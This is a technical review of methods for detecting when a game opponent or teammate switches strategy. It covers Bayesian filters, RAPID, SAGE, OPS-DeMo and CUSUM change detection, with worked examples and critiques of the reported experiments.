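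A model of Formula 1 racing has much more detailed transition probabilities. Under the 2026 rules, the cars draw half their power from a battery, so a driver considering an attack wants to know how much charge the car ahead has left. *Opponent State Inference Under Partial Observability* (Kleisarchaki, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model with 40 states, combining four battery modes, five levels of tyre wear and whether the rival can still use a temporary power boost. After each sector of the track, the model predicts the rival's next state, then updates that prediction using six signals, including top speed, sector time and braking point.

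The hidden state here mostly describes the opponent's resources, but it also reflects strategy. A car that is low on power may have run out of charge, which makes it a good target, or its driver may be saving charge to lure the car behind into a wasted attack. Several of the signals look alike in both cases, but in the model a car that is saving charge can go straight to full power, while a depleted one must first recover to a medium level. Tyre wear can only increase. A single hazard rate would ignore these constraints and treat every change as equally likely.

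In 20 simulated races, the filter identified the battery mode 96.8% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. It told deliberate saving from depletion 89.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was right about whether the boost was available only 61.2% of the time, also against 50%, because an unused boost barely affects the signals. These results are weak evidence about real races because the same model generated the races and interpreted them, a test that Kleisarchaki calls "deliberately circular". Kleisarchaki also doesn't explain why the baseline for the battery mode in a separate robustness test is lower, at 83.4%.

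Two of the model's assumptions would also matter in other games. It treats the six signals as independent, although using more battery power both raises the car's speed and shortens its sector time. As Kleisarchaki acknowledges, the model therefore counts some evidence twice, which makes its beliefs overconfident. It also assumes that rivals don't change their behaviour in response to being watched, which fits poorly with its purpose of detecting deliberate traps. The March 2026 version of the paper contains no results from real races, and Kleisarchaki advises against treating the model as validated before the fourth race of the season.

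### Fixed share, floors and forgetting

Online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions made one at a time, has almost the same fix, developed for a different problem. In its standard problem, a forecaster receives predictions from several "experts" and gives each expert a weight that shrinks with its errors. If the best expert changes over time, the forecaster needs a way to restore weight to one that did badly earlier. Under the fixed-share rule, the forecaster takes a fixed fraction of each expert's weight after each round and divides it equally among the others. When the experts are the policies in the opponent bank and the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, the weights are exactly the beliefs of the forward filter, and the shared fraction is the hazard rate.

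A result from online learning limits how much worse the filter can predict than an agent that knew the opponent's policy at every step, even if the opponent doesn't switch at random. The probability the filter gives to a sequence of moves is a sum over every possible history of switches, so it is at least the prior weight of the true history times the probability of the moves under that history. For two policies, 100 steps, one switch and a hazard rate of 0.05, that weight is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{98}$, and its natural logarithm is about −8.7. The filter's predictions are therefore at most 8.7 nats worse in total than that agent's, wherever the switch falls. If the opponent follows A for 50 steps and then B for 50, and each move occurs as often as expected under the current policy, plain updating is about 42 nats worse than that agent.

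A simpler option is to set a floor for each belief and renormalise. With a floor of 0.017, the belief in A again has a maximum of 0.983, but it takes three right moves to bring it below half, compared with two for the filter. The floor acts only when a belief would otherwise fall below it, whereas the filter moves some belief towards the other policy at every step.

A forgetting factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, discounts old evidence:

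$$\beta_t(\tau) \propto \pi_\tau(b_t \mid s_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau)^{\lambda}$$

In the two-move example, the forgetting agent multiplies its old log-odds by $\lambda$ at each step before adding the new evidence. With $\lambda = 0.7$, an unbroken run of left moves takes its belief in A to 0.990, and two right moves then bring it just below 0.5, much like the filter at a hazard rate of 0.05. The two methods differ when the opponent's moves carry no information. Ten such moves reduce the filter's belief to 0.67 but the forgetting agent's to 0.53, close to the 0.5 it would hold with no evidence. In a game where the candidate policies agree in most states, forgetting this strong would discard useful evidence faster than the opponent's moves could replace it.

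### Pairing a long memory with a short one

An agent can also keep two beliefs with different memories. SAGE, a method for improving how large language models play games, does this with playing styles in place of exact policies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combine a belief based on all completed games, $b_{\text{all}}$, with one based on the last ten, $b_{\text{cur}}$:

$$b_t(z) = 0.85\,b_{\text{all}}(z) + 0.15\,b_{\text{cur}}(z)$$

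where $z$ is a style such as "greedy" or "conservative". The language model sees how this combined belief has moved over the past few games and takes it into account when choosing a move. SAGE updates both beliefs only between games, so it can't follow a switch within one.

Chen and colleagues also put a floor of $10^{-12}$ under the likelihoods. This only keeps a single "impossible" action from eliminating a style for good. It doesn't limit how much evidence can build up, as a floor under the beliefs does. One such action can still lower a style's log-likelihood by 27.6 nats, as much as 20 contrary moves in the two-move example.

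The weights limit how much the recent belief can affect the combined belief. Suppose there are two styles and the opponent has just switched from one to the other. Even if the recent belief is certain of the new style, the combined belief still favours the old one until the all-history belief in the new style reaches about 0.41. By then the all-history belief is close to favouring the new style on its own. The recent belief can therefore alert the language model to a possible switch, but it rarely changes which style is rated most likely.

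Chen and colleagues tested SAGE against opponents that changed style at game 20 of 40. The games were Leduc Hold'em, which is a miniature poker, the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. For comparison, they ran a version with a Bayesian estimate and no recent window, and a fixed strategy close to equilibrium that ignored the opponent's style altogether. The table gives total payoffs before and after the change:

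| Game | SAGE | Bayesian version | Fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | +4 / +19 | −24 / +17 | −5 / +15 |
| Liar's Dice | +10 / +24 | +16 / +10 | +18 / +24 |
| Goofspiel | +62 / +236 | +11 / +46 | +15 / +92 |

Chen and colleagues attribute SAGE's advantage to faster adaptation, but the totals from before and after the opponent's change only partly support this. In Leduc Hold'em, SAGE and the Bayesian version earned almost the same after the change, so nearly all of the gap between them comes from earlier games. These totals are also noisy, since SAGE won 14 chips in one hand. In Liar's Dice, the fixed strategy did as well as SAGE after the change without tracking the opponent.

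The Goofspiel results are the best evidence for the two memories, although SAGE was already well ahead there before the opponent changed style. They also suggest that an outdated belief can be worse than none, because after the change the Bayesian version earned 46, compared with 92 for the fixed strategy and 139 for the language model playing without any of SAGE's additions.

### RAPID: mixing in the starting belief

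Another approach, which Mirsky and colleagues describe in their survey, lets beliefs decay towards the priors over time. This is how RAPID works. The name stands for "Responsive Action Planning with Intention Detection", and Sarratt and Jhala built it to help a computer player cooperate with a partner whose goal changes during the game. They took the idea from Bousquet and Warmuth's 2003 work on shifting experts. After each observed action, the belief in goal $i$ becomes

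$$P_t(i) = w\,P_0(i) + (1-w)\,\frac{P_{t-1}(i)\,e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j P_{t-1}(j)\,e^{-L_j}}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting belief, which is uniform, and $w$ is the mixing weight. The loss $L_i$ is 0 if goal $i$ predicted the action and 1 if it did not, so a wrong prediction multiplies a goal's weight by about 0.37. The fraction is an ordinary Bayesian update with this rough likelihood, and the first term gives every goal a minimum belief of $w P_0(i)$.

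Sarratt and Jhala tested RAPID in their cops-and-robbers game, using five mazes that differed in layout and number of robbers. Some mazes had one-way doors that could trap a careless player. Two of the partners switched, one on the eighth turn and the other at random, while the third always chased the robber that was nearest at the start. All three followed a planned path to their target, with 10% noise in their moves. Each agent played 100 trials with each partner in each maze.

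RAPID and an otherwise similar agent with plain Bayesian updating both planned by simulating 100 games per turn. The table shows the average number of actions that each had to observe after a switch before it ranked the true target first:

| Maze | One switch, plain Bayes | One switch, RAPID | Random switches, plain Bayes | Random switches, RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5.04 | 1.00 | 4.42 | 2.78 |
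| b | 18.04 | 23.30 | 12.96 | 11.72 |
| c | 7.57 | 9.06 | 12.92 | 8.10 |
| d | 15.87 | 11.75 | 15.48 | 9.45 |
| e | 18.70 | 11.79 | 8.85 | 6.09 |

RAPID recovered significantly faster, at the 1% level, in six of the ten cases: both cases in mazes a and e, and the cases with a randomly switching teammate in mazes c and d. The difference was not significant in the other four cases, and RAPID was slower in two of them.

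RAPID ranked the true target first significantly more often than plain updating in eight of the 15 combinations of maze and teammate, and significantly less often in four. Sarratt and Jhala take these mixed results as a sign that the method can be susceptible to noisy behaviour, the same trade-off seen in the false alarms of the two-move example. They suggest that better tuning might reduce the problem.

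RAPID also finished the game in significantly fewer steps in nine of the 15 cases and significantly more in one. But it did not consistently finish faster when its beliefs were more accurate. In maze c, with the teammate that switched once, RAPID had the right target less often than plain updating (52% of steps compared with 61%) but caught a robber sooner, after 27 steps instead of 35. In maze a, with the randomly switching teammate, it had the right target more often but took longer.

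An agent that always knew the teammate's current target took longer than RAPID in nine of the 15 cases. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that it may sometimes have committed too early to a target that the teammate later abandoned. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent was also slower in four of the five mazes when the teammate never switched. Capture times in this experiment evidently depend on much more than knowing the target, so the recovery times are better evidence for RAPID's update rule.

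### Which term gets the weight of 0.85?

Sarratt and Jhala report choosing a mixing weight of 0.85 by experiment. The formula as printed applies this weight to the uniform starting belief and only 0.15 to the updated one. With two goals, the belief in either goal therefore cannot exceed $0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.575$. After a long run of moves towards one goal, the belief in it settles at about 0.54, and a single contrary move lowers it to 0.47. The agent in effect follows the last move that distinguished the goals, even if that move was noise.

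If the weights were meant to be swapped, the belief would settle at about 0.89, and two contrary moves would lower it to 0.71 and then 0.47. Anyone who reimplements RAPID has to choose between the two readings, which produce very different agents.

The switching rates support the second reading. For two goals, mixing in a uniform belief with weight $w$ is the same as assuming a hazard rate of $w/2$. The printed formula therefore implies that the teammate changes its target on 42.5% of steps, while the reversed weights imply 7.5%. These rates rise with more goals but never exceed 85% and 15%, respectively. In RAPID's trials, the randomly switching teammate changed its target on between 10% and 15% of steps, much closer to the rate implied by the reversed weights. Sarratt and Jhala also write that an unlikely target can overtake the leader after "a small number of appropriate observations",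 which seems to mean more than one.

However, RAPID needed exactly one observation on average after the switch in maze a. The printed formula would produce this result if the teammate's first move after the switch always pointed to the new target, whereas the reversed weights would usually require a second move.

The later work doesn't settle the matter. *Tuning Belief Revision for Coordination with Inconsistent Teammates* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2015), published later that year, discusses how to tune the beliefs when observations are noisy. The follow-up, *Policy Communication for Coordination with Unknown Teammates* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2016), has no mixing term. It uses plain Bayesian updating with the same rough likelihood, although the teammate again switches targets at random. Santarra, who had published RAPID under the name Sarratt, describes the mixing technique in the 2016 thesis summary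 but does not repeat the formula or the weight.

### Asking instead of inferring

Every update rule so far has to wait for the opponent to act. The 2016 follow-up lets the agent ask its teammate in advance what it will do in a particular state. The value of asking about state $s$ is

$$U(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\,\big(V_{\text{new}}(a) - V_{\text{old}}(a)\big)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. $V_{\text{old}}(a)$ is what the agent's current plan would earn if the answer were $a$, and $V_{\text{new}}(a)$ is what it would earn after revising the plan. The value is never negative, since the agent can always keep its old plan, and the agent asks only when the value exceeds the cost of communicating.

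Asking about the opponent's next move can be worthwhile even when the agent is certain of the policy. In the version of the two-move example where a matching response wins 16⅔ and a mismatched one loses 16⅔, an agent that knows the opponent is following A earns 10 per step on average. If it also knew the next move, it would earn 16⅔, so the answer is worth 6⅔. At even odds, where the safe response earns 4, the answer is worth 12⅔.

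In the maze game, Sarratt and Jhala found that an agent with no prior models of its teammate asked it questions somewhat less often over 100 successive trials as it learned from what it saw. Santarra adds that the agents asked about branch points in the maze more often than about neighbouring cells, which makes sense because a teammate's choice there decides which robber it can reach. Asking questions depends on truthful answers, which a rival has no reason to give.

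## The running-error test: flagging a switch when the assumed policy fits badly

An agent can assume one policy at a time and drop it when the opponent's moves stop fitting, instead of spreading a belief over the whole opponent bank. This needs no hazard rate or transition probabilities. The agent does need a measure of how badly the assumed policy fits, and it has to tolerate some misfit, because even the right policy predicts some moves badly.

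### The Switching Agent Model

The Switching Agent Model (SAM), introduced by Everett and the subject of a further paper by Everett and Roberts in 2018, learns both a model of the opponent and a response to it. As Wong and colleagues describe it, the agent uses the states and actions it has observed to train a Bayesian neural network, which predicts the opponent's behaviour and gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. It learns its best response with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. When the opponent's behaviour changes, the agent learns a new response, and over time it builds a bank of opponent strategies with a response to each. Wong and colleagues group SAM with other methods that build such banks as they go.

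With a learned model of the opponent, nobody has to list the opponent's policies in advance. But a run of bad predictions could mean either that the opponent has switched policies or that the model is undertrained.

Mridul and colleagues left SAM out of their experiments because they found its decay parameters undefined and its definition of a policy ambiguous. The decay is the amount that the agent subtracts from the accumulated error at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't add up forever. Their own method, OPS-DeMo ("Online Policy Switch-Detection Model"), gives an explicit formula for the decay and avoids the ambiguity by fixing both banks before play begins.

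### The algorithm

OPS-DeMo keeps a running error for every policy in the opponent bank, all starting at zero, and picks one policy at random as its first assumption. When the opponent takes action $b$ in state $s$, the observed error of candidate $\tau$ is the probability that the candidate gave to all the other actions:

$$e_o = 1 - \pi_\tau(b \mid s)$$

An action that the candidate considered certain produces an error of 0, and one that it ruled out produces an error of 1.

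The agent then works out how much error to expect. If the opponent really is following $\tau$, each action occurs with probability $\pi_\tau(b \mid s)$ and produces an error of one minus that, so the expected error is

$$e_f = \sum_b \pi_\tau(b \mid s)\,\big(1 - \pi_\tau(b \mid s)\big)$$

If the opponent is following some other policy, the expected error depends on which one. Mridul and colleagues average over all possible policies. With $n$ available actions, each action is then equally likely on average, which gives

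$$e_{nf} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The decay is a weighted average of the two expectations:

$$d = \alpha\, e_f + (1-\alpha)\, e_{nf}$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strictness factor. At high strictness, the decay is barely larger than the error a correct policy would produce, so a candidate must fit almost as well as the true policy to keep its running error down. Lower strictness allows a looser fit. The agent recomputes the decay in every state because a policy may select one move almost every time in some states and vary its moves in others.

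At each step the agent does the following:

1. For every candidate, add the observed error to the running error and subtract the decay.
2. Raise any negative running error to zero, and lower any that exceeds the threshold to the threshold.
3. If the assumed policy's error is at the threshold, declare a switch. Assume the candidate with the lowest running error instead, and halve that error.
4. Play the stored response to the assumed policy.

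The limits in step 2 keep old evidence from accumulating indefinitely, as the prediction step does in a hidden Markov filter. Because no error falls below zero, a long stretch of good predictions from the assumed policy can't offset later bad ones. The upper limit means that a policy the opponent hasn't used for 1,000 steps is no further from acceptance than one it abandoned 50 steps ago. Plain Bayesian updating has neither limit, which is why it lags so long after a switch.

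OPS-DeMo tracks running errors rather than probabilities. It outputs one policy with no measure of confidence, so an agent in the two-move example would have no direct way to tell when the safe response is worth playing.

### A switch in the two-move example

Policy A moves left with probability 0.8, so its expected error when correct is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. With two possible moves, $e_{nf}$ is 0.5. At a strictness of 0.9, the decay is therefore $0.9 \times 0.32 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.338$, and by symmetry it is the same for policy B. Each move changes the running errors as follows:

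| Opponent's move | Change in A's error | Change in B's error |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.138 | +0.462 |
| Right | +0.462 | −0.138 |

While the opponent follows A, it moves left four times in five. A's error falls by an average of 0.018 per step, and B's rises by 0.342. If the threshold is 3, for example, A's error may be at zero and B's at 3 after the opponent has followed A for a long time.

The opponent now switches to B. A's error starts to rise by 0.342 per step and reaches the threshold after about 9 steps. The agent loses about 180 points during that delay, at 20 points a step. Over the same 9 steps, B's error falls only from 3 to about 2.84, if every step has its average effect. That is still the lowest error in the bank, so the agent adopts B.

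Without the halving, a single left move, which B makes one time in five, would push B's error from 2.84 past the threshold, and the agent would return to A. Halving lowers the error to 1.42, so it then takes four left moves in a row to trigger an alarm.

At 0.018 per step, B's error takes about another 80 steps to fall from 1.42 to zero. This doesn't directly hurt the agent's play, since it is already using the right response. But the random ups and downs are much bigger than the average fall, and about one time in four they carry the error back up to 3 before it reaches zero. If the opponent really does return to A in this period, the agent also notices sooner, in about 5 steps instead of 9. So for some time after every switch, the agent abandons its new assumption more readily, even when that assumption is correct.

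Mridul and colleagues saw the same pattern in their game, where the running error rose quickly after a switch and fell back slowly.

### What strictness buys

In the two-move example, the right policy's error changes by $-0.18(1-\alpha)$ per step on average, and the wrong policy's error by $0.18(1+\alpha)$. Raising the strictness $\alpha$ makes the wrong policy's error climb faster, but it also makes the right policy's error fall more slowly. At a strictness of 1, the right policy's error no longer falls on average, and random variation eventually brings it to any threshold.

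The table uses the four settings that Mridul and colleagues tried, again with a threshold of 3. Each detection time is the threshold divided by the average rise. One column covers a harder game, in which A and B differ in only a quarter of the steps and both follow A's probabilities in the rest. The last column gives the average time the running error takes to go from zero to the threshold by chance when the assumed policy is correct.

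| Strictness | Right policy's error, per step | Wrong policy's error, per step | Steps to detect a switch | Steps to detect it in the harder game | Steps until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.036 | +0.324 | 9.3 | 56 | about 720 |
| 0.9 | −0.018 | +0.342 | 8.8 | 42 | about 340 |
| 0.95 | −0.009 | +0.351 | 8.5 | 37 | about 240 |
| 0.99 | −0.002 | +0.358 | 8.4 | 34 | about 190 |

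In the original example, raising the strictness from 0.8 to 0.99 isn't worthwhile, because it shortens the delay by less than one step and makes false alarms almost four times as frequent. At a strictness of 0.9, the agent loses roughly 100 points with each false alarm, because it plays the response to B for about five steps before B's error also reaches the threshold.

A strictness of 0 with a threshold of 1.2 detects switches faster and raises fewer false alarms than a strictness of 0.9 with a threshold of 3. At a strictness of 0, each move raises or lowers the errors by exactly 0.3, which makes them proportional to the log-odds between A and B. The test is then a scaled version of CUSUM, a standard change detector. With the threshold at 1.2, it detects a switch in about 6 steps from an error of zero and raises a false alarm about every 560 steps. B's error has also reached zero by the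 time of the alarm, so there is no long recovery.

The same setting fails completely in the harder game. In states where the candidates agree, the log-odds don't change, but both running errors fall, because the opponent's moves fit the wrong policy as well as the right one and the decay exceeds the average observed error. At a strictness of 0, the wrong policy's error gains 0.18 in a quarter of the steps and loses 0.18 in the others, so on average it doesn't build up. Strictness limits this loss, so the harder game is where it helps, cutting the detection time from 56 steps to 34.

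High strictness has even less of a downside when the policies are nearly deterministic, as trained policies often are. In a grid game with five actions and deterministic candidate policies, the right policy produces no errors, so it can't cause a false alarm. The decay is $0.8(1-\alpha)$, and the wrong policy's error grows only if the opponent contradicts it in a larger share of steps than that. The share is 16% at a strictness of 0.8, 8% at 0.9 and 0.8% at 0.99. In a pursuit game, where both targets may lie in the same direction for long stretches, this difference could determine whether the agent notices a switch.

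A strictness factor that works in one game may be a bad choice in another, and tuning it separately from the threshold makes little sense. Mridul and colleagues found that the assumed policy in their predator game was right more often as strictness rose through the four settings. They also warn that natural noise may cause false positives at higher strictness.

### Policies the test cannot reject

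Suppose that a candidate gives the available actions probabilities $p(b)$ while the opponent really plays them with probabilities $q(b)$. Putting the definitions together, the candidate's running error changes on average by

$$\alpha \sum_b p(b)^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{n} - \sum_b q(b)\,p(b)$$

per step. The opponent's true behaviour enters only through the last sum, which measures how often the opponent picks actions that the candidate favours. Two kinds of wrong candidate can escape detection as a result.

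One is a candidate that chooses uniformly at random. Every $p(b)$ is then $1/n$, all three terms reduce to multiples of $1/n$, and the total is zero whatever the opponent does. The error doesn't change at any single step either, because every action produces the same observed error and the decay always equals it. Suppose we add a third policy to the two-move example that moves left half the time. Its running error starts at zero and stays there, so after the first alarm it has the lowest error in the bank or ties for it. If the agent then assumes this policy, no observation can trigger another alarm, and the test is disabled for the rest of the game.

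The likelihoods do not have this problem. If the opponent moves at random, they favour the uniform policy over A by about 0.22 nats per step, which is enough to reach 95% confidence from even odds in about 13 steps. Mridul and colleagues acknowledge that uniform policies are hard to check and leave the problem for future work.

The test also misses a mismatch when the assumed policy favors the same action as the opponent, but less strongly. Suppose the assumed policy moves left with probability 0.6 and the opponent moves left with probability 0.9. At a strictness of 0.9, the decay is $0.9 \times 0.48 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.482$. The average observed error is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, so the running error falls by 0.062 per step on average. Changing the strictness doesn't help, because the decay always lies between 0.48 and 0.5, above the average observed error.

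The wrong policy produces a lower error than it would if it were right. Against an opponent that moved left 60% of the time, the average observed error would be 0.48 and the running error would fall by only 0.002 per step. An opponent that always picks the action the candidate policy makes most likely produces the lowest error of any opponent, although it isn't following a policy that picks this action 60% of the time.

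A likelihood test would separate the two policies at about 0.23 nats per step, again reaching 95% confidence in around 13 steps, because it compares the candidates with each other. OPS-DeMo tests the assumed policy alone and checks the others only after an alarm. Scoring each move by its log-probability wouldn't be enough to fix this, since a 60% policy also assigns more probability on average to a 90% opponent's moves than to its own.

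The test misses switches in only one direction. If the agent assumes the 90% policy and the opponent switches to the 60% one, the running error rises by 0.208 per step and reaches a threshold of 3 in about 14 steps. The failure matters most when the bank contains bold and cautious versions of the same behaviour, such as a poker player who bluffs often and one who bluffs almost always. The two may call for different responses, but an agent that assumes the less extreme version won't detect a switch to the more extreme one.

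### The predator experiment

Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in the two-predator game, where Predator A has to work out which prey its partner is chasing. The prey move at random. Predator A earns points for the catch, but loses one point for each step on which it isn't next to a prey and one for each collision. Rewards are deliberately sparse so that Predator A can infer little from them about its partner's policy.

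All the policies were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Predator B's training added a penalty for distance from its target, to make it chase that prey. The baseline was a single PPO policy for Predator A, trained for up to a million iterations with a partner that switched policies every 100 steps. This policy chose each move from the current state of the grid alone, with no record of what its partner had done.

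Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the rewards per episode were:

| Agent | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPS-DeMo with PPO responses | 89.97 | 18.79 |
| Single PPO policy | 60.14 | 53.02 |

The mean is 49.6% higher with OPS-DeMo. Mridul and colleagues attribute the difference to failed episodes, in which the predators don't catch both prey within 40 steps and miss the 100 points. The figures fit this explanation. If every success scored about 93 points and every failure about −25, failure rates of roughly 3% for OPS-DeMo and 28% for the single policy would produce both means and both standard deviations. Real episode scores vary more than this, so these rates are only estimates.

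A gap this large shows that Predator A gains a great deal from tracking its partner's target, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly OPS-DeMo detects a switch. At most about two in five episodes contain a switch, and the true share is probably well below that. A mean reward near 90 allows for only about ten penalty points per episode, which suggests that most hunts end early. OPS-DeMo also carries its running errors over from one episode to the next, so an agent that identified its partner's target late in one hunt could use that knowledge in several more.

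The single policy has to guess the target from the positions on the grid in every episode, including the many without a switch. Its estimated failure rate of 28% is too high for mid-episode switches to be the main cause, unless most episodes run close to the limit. Much of OPS-DeMo's advantage may therefore come simply from remembering the partner's recent moves. A comparison with a PPO policy that also received those moves as input would have tested this. Training may also have contributed, since OPS-DeMo used two specialised responses, each with the same training limit as the one general policy.

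Mridul and colleagues could also have compared OPS-DeMo with a forward filter over the same two policies. The filter needs the same information as OPS-DeMo, plus a hazard rate, so the comparison would have shown whether the running error is a better way to process that information. A comparison with an agent told B's target at every step would have given the post-switch regret, meaning the reward lost in a window after each switch compared with an agent that knows the new policy. They left out BPR+ and its deep version because they object to reward-based detection in continuous play, although their own game is divided into short episodes, each with a return.

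They also don't state the threshold or give a detection delay in steps. Their charts show the running errors for partners that switch every 100 and every 200 steps, and how often the assumed policy was right, but accuracy over a whole run doesn't separate errors caused by slow detection from errors caused by false alarms. If the opponent switches every 100 steps, an agent that takes 10 steps to notice each switch and makes no other mistakes is right 90% of the time, and so is an agent that notices every switch at once but loses 10 steps per interval to false alarms. The two agents need opposite corrections to the strictness factor.

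Nobody seems to have filled these gaps or replicated the paper by Mridul and colleagues since. The DBLP bibliography lists only the paper's original 2024 version.

### Better-founded thresholds and sharper tests

*Enhanced decision framework for two-player zero-sum Markov games with diverse opponent policies* (2025) addresses a related problem in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Its agent also judges which policy the opponent is using before choosing a response, but it calculates the threshold for that judgment, and the paper includes a proof that the criterion minimises the probability of a mistake. The experiments covered a grid world, video games and simulated air combat between drones. OPS-DeMo has no comparable rule for setting its threshold, although the choice can matter a great deal. In the two-move example with a strictness of 0, raising the threshold from 1.2 to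 1.5 adds less than two steps of delay and cuts the false-alarm rate to a quarter.

*Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) directly measures how methods perform just after a switch. Its benchmark has twelve small games, four each of cooperation, coordination and conflict, in which every player has three moves. One learner faces three opponents that switch every 200 rounds and may also switch at random, with a probability of 0.01 per round. For the 100 rounds after a switch, the benchmark adds up how much worse each method predicts the opponents' moves than a predictor that knew their new policies. It separately records the probability each method gives to the policy actually in use.

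The comparison includes belief-tracking baselines that the predator experiment lacks. One is a Bayesian filter over a fixed set of opponent models, and another adds a prediction step that allows for switches. Over 120 combinations of game and random seed, the filter with the prediction step had the lowest average prediction loss after a switch, lower than the paper's own method, which learns its opponent models during play. OPS-DeMo was not tested, but this filter is a clear standard to compare it against, because it uses the same kind of stored opponent models and the only other input it needs is a switching probability.

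## Change-point detectors that reset the belief

Like the forward filter and the running-error test, a change-point detector stops old evidence from piling up, but it also estimates when the opponent switched policies. It finds the step at which the opponent's moves stopped fitting the old policy, discards the evidence from before that step, and identifies the new policy from the moves that followed. Between switches, the agent can use plain Bayesian updating because no evidence about an earlier policy is left to slow it down. However, the agent keeps an outdated belief if the detector misses a switch and discards a correct one after a false alarm.

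### CUSUM and its delay law

The standard detector for a switch between two known policies is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. If the opponent has been following A and may switch to B, the agent updates one number at every step:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln \frac{\pi_B(b_n \mid s_n)}{\pi_A(b_n \mid s_n)}\right)$$

The detector declares a switch when $W$ reaches a threshold. Each move adds its evidence for B over A to $W$, and the floor at zero serves the same purpose as in the running-error test. The last step at which $W$ was zero is an estimate of the change point.

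A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and longer delays. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden put this trade-off in exact form in 1971. Among all detectors that run for at least $\gamma$ steps on average before a false alarm, he looked for the one with the shortest worst-case delay. CUSUM is the best detector by this standard for every $\gamma$, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes, and when $\gamma$ is large its average delay is roughly

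$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(B \,\|\, A)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the intuition. Limiting false alarms to one in $\gamma$ steps requires about $\ln \gamma$ nats of evidence, and each step after the switch adds $D$ nats on average.

In the two-move example, limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 steps requires $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats of evidence. Evidence accumulates at 0.83 nats per step, so the delay is about 8 steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than three steps. If the policies moved left with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps would be about 340 steps.

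The formula is an approximation, but the exact values are easy to compute for this small game. A threshold of 6.9 corresponds to a lead of five right moves over left ones. CUSUM then takes 7.8 steps on average to detect a switch and raises a false alarm about every 2,270 steps. A lead of four gives the same test as the running error with a strictness of 0 and a threshold of 1.2. It takes about 6 steps on average to detect a switch and raises a false alarm every 560. If the opponent switches every 100 steps, a lead of four is better because it loses about 145 points per 100 steps to delays and false alarms, compared with about 160 for a lead of five.

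When the alarm goes off, the agent should keep the evidence from moves since the estimated change point. If the lead is five, those moves already favour B by about 1,000 to one. An agent that resets to even odds at the alarm needs about five more steps to be 95% sure of B.

With more than two policies in the bank, the agent can run one CUSUM for each alternative to the current policy. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, suggest that when the alarm sounds, the agent adopt the alternative with the most evidence and restart the test with that policy as the baseline. They expect this to work well if the switches are far enough apart and the policies differ clearly.

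### A detector that sees only rewards

CUSUM requires the likelihoods, but an agent without them can look for changes in its rewards. For example, PACE, the method in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, resets when reward drops. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested another reward-based detector, Patterns of Past Rewards, on two cooperating agents. One agent saw the colour of a goal and sent a message, and the other had to move to the goal. After 20,000 training episodes, the experimenters changed either the landmarks' colours or which landmark earned the reward. The agents' policies changed only through learning, so this is indirect evidence about opponents that switch.

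The detector averages the returns of the last eight episodes, measures how much that average is moving, and tests whether the recent movement differs from what came before. When the rewarded landmark changed, it took 251 episodes on average to raise an alarm, after about 11 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change. A simpler version that tested the averaged returns directly took 104 episodes, but it had already raised 298 false alarms, or one every 67 episodes. An alarm within 104 episodes is therefore weak evidence that it detected the change. A third version used the unprocessed returns and missed the change in two of three runs. Each episode lasted 25 steps, so even the full detector took over 6,000 steps to raise an alarm.

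### Tracking the time since the last switch

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Adams and MacKay describe in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), keeps a probability for every possible "run length", the number of steps since the last switch. This avoids a hard decision about whether a switch has happened. Fearnhead and Liu developed the same idea independently in 2007, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

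For an opponent with a known bank, the method works as follows. Each run length comes with its own belief over the bank, based only on the moves since that run began. When a new move arrives, the agent weights each run length by the probability it gave to that move. A run can then either grow by one step or end, in which case the run length returns to zero and its belief returns to the starting one. The hazard function gives the probability that a run ends at length $\tau$:

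$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)}{\sum_{t \ge \tau} P_{\text{gap}}(t)}$$

where $P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)$ is the probability that the opponent keeps a policy for exactly $\tau$ steps. After a real switch, the long runs predict the new moves badly and lose weight to the short ones.

If the hazard is constant and the bank is known, tracking run lengths gains nothing over the forward filter. Summing the belief over run lengths gives exactly the filter's belief, once the hazard is adjusted for the fact that the model draws a new policy after each run and may draw the old one again. With two equally likely policies, half of these draws leave the policy unchanged, so a hazard of 0.05 here matches 0.025 in the filter.

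Run lengths become useful when the chance of a switch depends on how long the opponent has kept its policy. Suppose the switching interval is equally likely to be any number of steps from 80 to 120. The hazard is then zero for the first 79 steps, about 0.05 at step 100 and 0.5 at step 119. An agent that is sure when the last switch happened can treat a few odd moves 30 steps later as noise, but treat the same moves 110 steps later as evidence of a new switch. The basic forward filter can't make this distinction.

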